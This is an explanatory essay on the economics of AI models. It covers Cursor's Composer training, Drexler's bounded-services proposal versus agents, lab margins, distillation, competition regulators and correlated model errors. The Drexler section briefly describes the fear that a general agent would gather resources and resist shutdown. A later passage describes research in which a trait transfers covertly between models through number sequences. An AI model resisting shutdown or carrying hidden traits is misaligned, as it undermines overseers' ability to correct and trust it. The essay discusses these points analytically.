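Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has gone further than most in training its own specialized model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes the process. Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. It continued pre-training the model on mostly code, then briefly fine-tuned it on programming tasks. Next, it used large-scale RL to train the model on programming problems in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools the model would have in the product. The training rewarded correct and concise code, and a length penalty taught the model to finish easy tasks quickly.

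Cursor's results also suggest that RL can add new abilities, not only make existing ones more reliable. During RL, Composer 2's average score improved, and so did its best score across several attempts at each problem. The second improvement suggests it learned to solve problems it previously could not solve within that number of attempts. This is evidence against a broad reading of the Tsinghua study Patel cited, at least for programming and at this scale of training.

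The table compares Composer 2 with its base model and two frontier models of the time. CursorBench is Cursor's own test, and the other two are public. Where a cell has two scores, the model's developer published the second.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
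| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model, Kimi, on CursorBench, but less than one point higher on SWE-bench Multilingual if we use Moonshot's own score for Kimi. Models attempt CursorBench's tasks, which come from Cursor's engineers, inside Cursor's scaffolding, so part of the gain probably comes from practice with this particular product. This helps Cursor because its users write short, vague requests like those in CursorBench. The typical CursorBench request is 390 characters long and requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in the SWE-bench tests.

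The main benefit was price. Cursor found that Composer 2 cost about as much per task as smaller models, or as frontier models set to low effort. Cursor later reported that the model's successor, Composer 2.5, which uses the same base model, scored 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench at $0.55 per task. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.8% at $11.02 and GPT-5.5 scored 64.3% at $4.37, both at their highest listed settings. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task.

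This is good evidence that a company can adapt an open-weight model to one kind of work and nearly match the frontier at a small fraction of the price. But Anthropic's Fable 5 soon beat Composer 2.5 on the same test, scoring 72.9% at $18.02 per task. Composer 2.5 also trailed one of the best general models on Terminal-Bench when it came out, scoring 69.3% against the 82.7% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5.

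The training also took a lot of computation. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, says that the company's own training accounted for 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5, and the Kimi base for the rest. Cursor then sought more computing power. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, and in July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model the two had trained together, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, which gave Cursor access to what it called "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (Cursor, 2026). By the end of November the programming tool had been renamed Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. A company that had succeeded with a specialized model thus joined a frontier lab and contributed its experience to that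 lab's general model.

### Drexler's services and the demand for agents

Some researchers prefer many specialized systems for safety reasons. Eric Drexler made the best-known version of this case, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He observed that AI development is itself a set of tasks, such as choosing data, designing networks and testing the results. As AI automates these tasks, developers can produce a new service for any job people want done. Together, these services could eventually do everything a general agent could, including developing further services, without any one system pursuing its own goals across all of them.

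In Drexler's proposal, each service does a bounded job with limited time and resources. To design a bridge, an engineer might have one service propose designs and others look for faults, then choose among the results. The usual fear about a very capable general agent is that it will gather resources and resist being switched off, since both would help it achieve almost any long-term goal. A service whose job ends when it delivers a design has much less reason to do either. Drexler accepted that people could still build general agents, but he claimed that nobody needs one to reach a very high level of capability, and that advanced services would help people manage the agents that do appear.

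Critics reply that users will pay for agents that act across tasks. The essayist Gwern Branwen made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that competition favors agents because they are faster than systems that wait for a person to approve each step. Agents can also learn faster by choosing which actions to try and which information to gather. Douglas predicts that robotics companies will replace separate planning and movement models with one network, which adds a technical reason to expect integration.

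The products now on sale support the critics' view that there is demand for agents. Amazon and Cursor both advertise that their models can carry out long tasks without supervision. Cursor's Composer is closer to what Drexler had in mind, because a typical job ends when it has changed some code. But that limit does not come from its specialized training. Composer began as a general model, and it can run commands and search the web. During training, Cursor confined it by running each task in a separate virtual machine and filtering its internet traffic. Developers can restrict a general model in the same ways, so Drexler's safety argument supports limiting what a system may do more than it supports narrowing what the system knows.

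Karpathy's home agent fits both sides of this argument. He told Guo that it replaced six apps and lets him control his lights, heating, music and security cameras by text message. When a camera detects movement, the agent passes the images to a Qwen vision model, which identifies what has arrived. Karpathy had not given the agent access to his email or calendar, mostly because of security and privacy concerns.

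## Whether the leading labs can keep their lead, and what follows if they do

A lab that trains a frontier model has to recover the cost before competitors offer something as good for less. If it can't, much of the money will go to companies that build on models rather than to those that train them. Satya Nadella made this argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

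Nadella said a model company may suffer a "winner's curse", economists' term for auctions in which the winner pays too much. In his version, a lab pays for a breakthrough that is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity. He expects a fairly capable open-weight model will always exist. A company with its own data and good scaffolding could train such a model further and stop paying the lab. He also accepted that if one model were far better than all its rivals, it would take the whole market.

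Dylan Patel replied that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, had risen from well below 40% to above 60% during 2025. He said this happened even though there were more Chinese open-weight models than ever and OpenAI, Google and xAI had become competitive.

### One model that learns every job

Dwarkesh Patel raised a more serious problem for Nadella. People become valuable by learning at work, and future models may do the same. Copies of one model would then work throughout the economy, and its maker could combine what they all learned. The model with the most customers would improve fastest, which would attract even more customers.

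Nadella conceded that if a single model saw all the data and learned continuously, it would be "game set match". But he doubted this would happen in every field, country and type of business at once. He compared models to databases, several kinds of which have survived because customers need different things.

The scenario also requires customers to let the lab train on their data. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on data from their business products, and a bank has little reason to let a lab teach the bank's methods to its competitors. The lab would also need a way to merge millions of lessons without damaging the model's existing skills, which Karpathy says developers still can't do reliably.

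By June 2026 Nadella sounded more worried. In *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* (Nadella, 2026), he warned of "a few models that eat everything they see" and feared that companies' own knowledge would become a commodity. He compared the danger to the outsourcing that hollowed out industrial regions, and predicted that voters and governments would not tolerate it. The Decoder's article *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* contrasted this with his remark in March 2025 that models were becoming commodities.

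Nadella's remedy is for each company to build AI capability that it owns, by writing private tests of the results it cares about and using RL to train models on records of its own work. He judges a company's control by whether it can replace the general model without losing this expertise. The company would keep its tests and records, which it can use with any model. But it would have to repeat the training on the new model, because fine-tuned parameters belong to one particular model.

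Microsoft would benefit if companies took this advice. Shortly before the essay, Nadella said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that an agent for the food company Land O'Lakes had got the same result with a 5-billion-parameter model as with a 500-billion-parameter one. He also agreed that the deep customization Microsoft was offering worked only with its own models, which makes his test harder to pass. In ProMarket, Javaid Sofi supported easy switching between models but pointed out that Nadella's advice would steer spending to Microsoft's cloud, which earns money whichever model wins. Sofi wants customers to be able to change clouds just as easily.

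### Margins and application companies

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and added third-quarter results in November, which gave outsiders much more information about its costs. The table uses figures from Sacra's *Anthropic* and Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026). The compute costs for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

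| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned about 40 cents per dollar of compute in early 2025. The improvement since then supports Dylan Patel's view. The decline in the third quarter is weak evidence for Nadella's view, because Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 3%, from one quarter to the next. The operating loss also includes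 a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

These figures don't give a gross margin because they combine the compute costs of training and serving. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic also leaves out its revenue and cost per token. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That is well below Dylan Patel's figure for late 2025, but the two estimates may count different costs.

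Anthropic's results don't mean that every leading lab can make a profit. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic also has to keep renewing its lead. Lorica found that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that must pay for its aircraft whether or not it fills the seats. If customers moved to cheaper models, much of this cost would remain.

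Companies that build applications on these models face a different risk. Critics call some of their products "GPT wrappers" because they add little more than an interface and instructions to someone else's model. Nadella told the Patels that the idea of building a successful company this way had "probably gotten debunked", which is close to Altman's warning to startups. He said Microsoft's Excel agent was different because it had been taught to work with formulas directly, not just with images of the screen. Dwarkesh Patel objected that if a model could use a computer as well as a person can, it would open the formulas itself. Nadella answered that direct access would still use fewer tokens.

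Investors see room for both sides. *Nadella's truth*, by the investor behind MBI Deep Dives, leaned toward Nadella but noted that the head of the largest established software company has reasons to believe in this future. Sacra, which sells research to investors, cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a maker of contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. An application company can therefore take its spending away from a supplier that becomes a rival, provided another good supplier exists. Such moves could hurt Anthropic, whose five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

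### The economics of copying

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion to train a model, and each unit of work costs $1 to serve. If it sells a billion units, it breaks even at a price of $2. If two such labs split the market evenly, each must charge $3, because each recovers its training cost from half as many sales. A lab with more sales can always undercut a smaller one, so the market tends toward monopoly.

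Copying works against this. A firm that makes an equally good model for a tenth of the training cost, and also sells a billion units, breaks even at $1.10. The original lab can't match that price and recover its investment. But if the copier sells only 100 million units, it must charge $2 to break even, the same as the original lab.

The price the original lab must charge also depends on how long a copy takes to appear. Suppose the lab would sell its billion units at a steady rate over a year, but loses all its customers when a copy arrives. If the copy takes four months, the lab must recover its $1 billion from a third of the units and charge $4 per unit. If it takes eight months, $2.50 is enough. Open-weight models are now about four months behind closed ones, so a lab needs customers who will pay a high price for early access, or who will stay after cheaper models catch up. Anthropic seems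 to have many of both.

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition at the time but warned that the market could later tip toward one or a few firms. Training costs favor large firms, and so does the ability of one model to serve many industries. A lab may also gain an advantage from its users' data or from a partner that controls chips and distribution. But customers can switch models easily, and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In an earlier paper, they expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward monopoly while competition remained intense among models behind the frontier. The market in late 2026 looks much as they expected, except that several labs share the frontier.

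### How cheap copying has been

In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, a leaked memo by a Google engineer. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked two months earlier, and volunteers were already adapting it for about $100. The engineer argued that Google could not compete with free models of similar quality and should work with the people improving them.

The memo was right that adaptation would become cheap, but the volunteers' models were further behind than they looked. Later in 2023, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*). Human raters at first judged these models about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but had closed little of the gap with it on tasks the copied answers did not cover. Using a stronger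 base model helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

DeepSeek's R1 was a more serious challenge. In January 2025 it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI then told the Financial Times that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, which its terms of use forbid. In material published with its *Nature* paper on R1 that September, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

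DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, the model R1 is built on, cost about $5.6 million, and that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000. These figures leave out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips, so they understate what a new competitor would have to spend. DeepSeek also published several methods for making training more efficient, so distillation doesn't explain all of the savings.

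In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's alleged total is modest compared with the 800,000 or so examples it had used to make its small reasoning models from R1. The other two totals are large enough to matter, but they don't measure how much the labs' models improved as a result.

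Labs have tried to make copying harder. OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since o1, partly to protect its advantage. The reasoning is more useful to a copier than the final answer. Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from its services in 2025, and in 2026 it described new tools for detecting distillation in its traffic. Labs can't easily block copiers without obstructing honest customers who also send many requests. Distillation is a normal technique when the model's owner agrees to it. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft, which has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, gets some of its own models' performance from distillation.

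If these defenses work, they will also affect specialized models. Cursor's Composer and Harvey's legal model both began as Moonshot models, and outsiders can't yet tell how much Moonshot learned from Claude. If it learned a lot, then some of the best specialized models depend indirectly on the general models they compete with, and better protection for Claude would leave their makers with weaker models to start from. If it learned little, Moonshot's models show that a lab can approach the frontier through its own research.

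### What competition authorities found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its first report on general models in September 2023. It thought competition could develop well if new developers could get data and computing power and customers could switch easily. By April 2024 it was more concerned. It had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies (Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia), and feared the companies could use their control of chips, cloud services and popular products to shape the market for models.

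The CMA then reviewed several of these partnerships but did not block any. It decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, did not qualify for investigation under merger law. Those decisions concerned how much control the investors had gained, so they don't show that the market is competitive. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry into cloud computing recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

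Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined the contracts behind the same three partnerships in a January 2025 report. The cloud companies had gained rights to share in the labs' revenue, some control over their decisions, and access to sensitive technical information. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to change clouds and for other developers to get computing power, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The FTC had also opened a wider antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, covering its cloud and AI businesses. (Its 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI concerns consumer protection.)

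These contracts affect who earns the money. Strauss and O'Reilly note that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. The same three companies also rent computers to companies that run open-weight models, so they can do well whether general or specialized models win. A market with thousands of specialized models could still depend on these three cloud providers.

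### When many models make the same mistake

Concentration also creates a risk unrelated to prices. If most employers screen applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects may be unable to find work. Researchers call this shared reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same group of applicants. Each can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both.

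For example, suppose one of three applicants is much better than the other two. A human evaluator ranks the best applicant first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. The algorithm does better, ranking the same applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices. One of them gets the best applicant 70% + 15% = 85% of the time.
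- If each uses its own evaluator, the first firm gets the best applicant 60% of the time. When it misses, the second firm's evaluator compares the best applicant with the one other person left and chooses correctly 72.5% of the time (60% plus half of 25%). One of the firms therefore succeeds 60% + 40% × 72.5% = 89% of the time.

The second evaluator can correct the first one's mistake, but using the same algorithm twice only repeats its ranking. With these numbers, each firm still does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had.

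Using different companies' models doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues measured the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same design, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this agreement may come from questions with an especially tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key. The researchers also found correlated errors when models screened résumés, and the hiring outcomes matched what theories of monoculture predict.

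Models distilled from the same few teachers would probably be even more alike, because a student learns its teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers. Filtering out visible mistakes may not prevent this. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference transferred when both models started from the same base model, but generally not when they started from different ones.

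A thousand companies that fine-tune the same open-weight model could therefore share many of its faults. Training on each company's own data would make their models differ on the tasks the data cover, but might leave errors on other tasks unchanged. The possibility of shared faults also weakens Drexler's proposal to have some AI services check the work of others. A company that wants an independent check should compare the checking model's errors with those of the model it checks on the company's own tasks, because models with different names and suppliers may still fail on the same cases.
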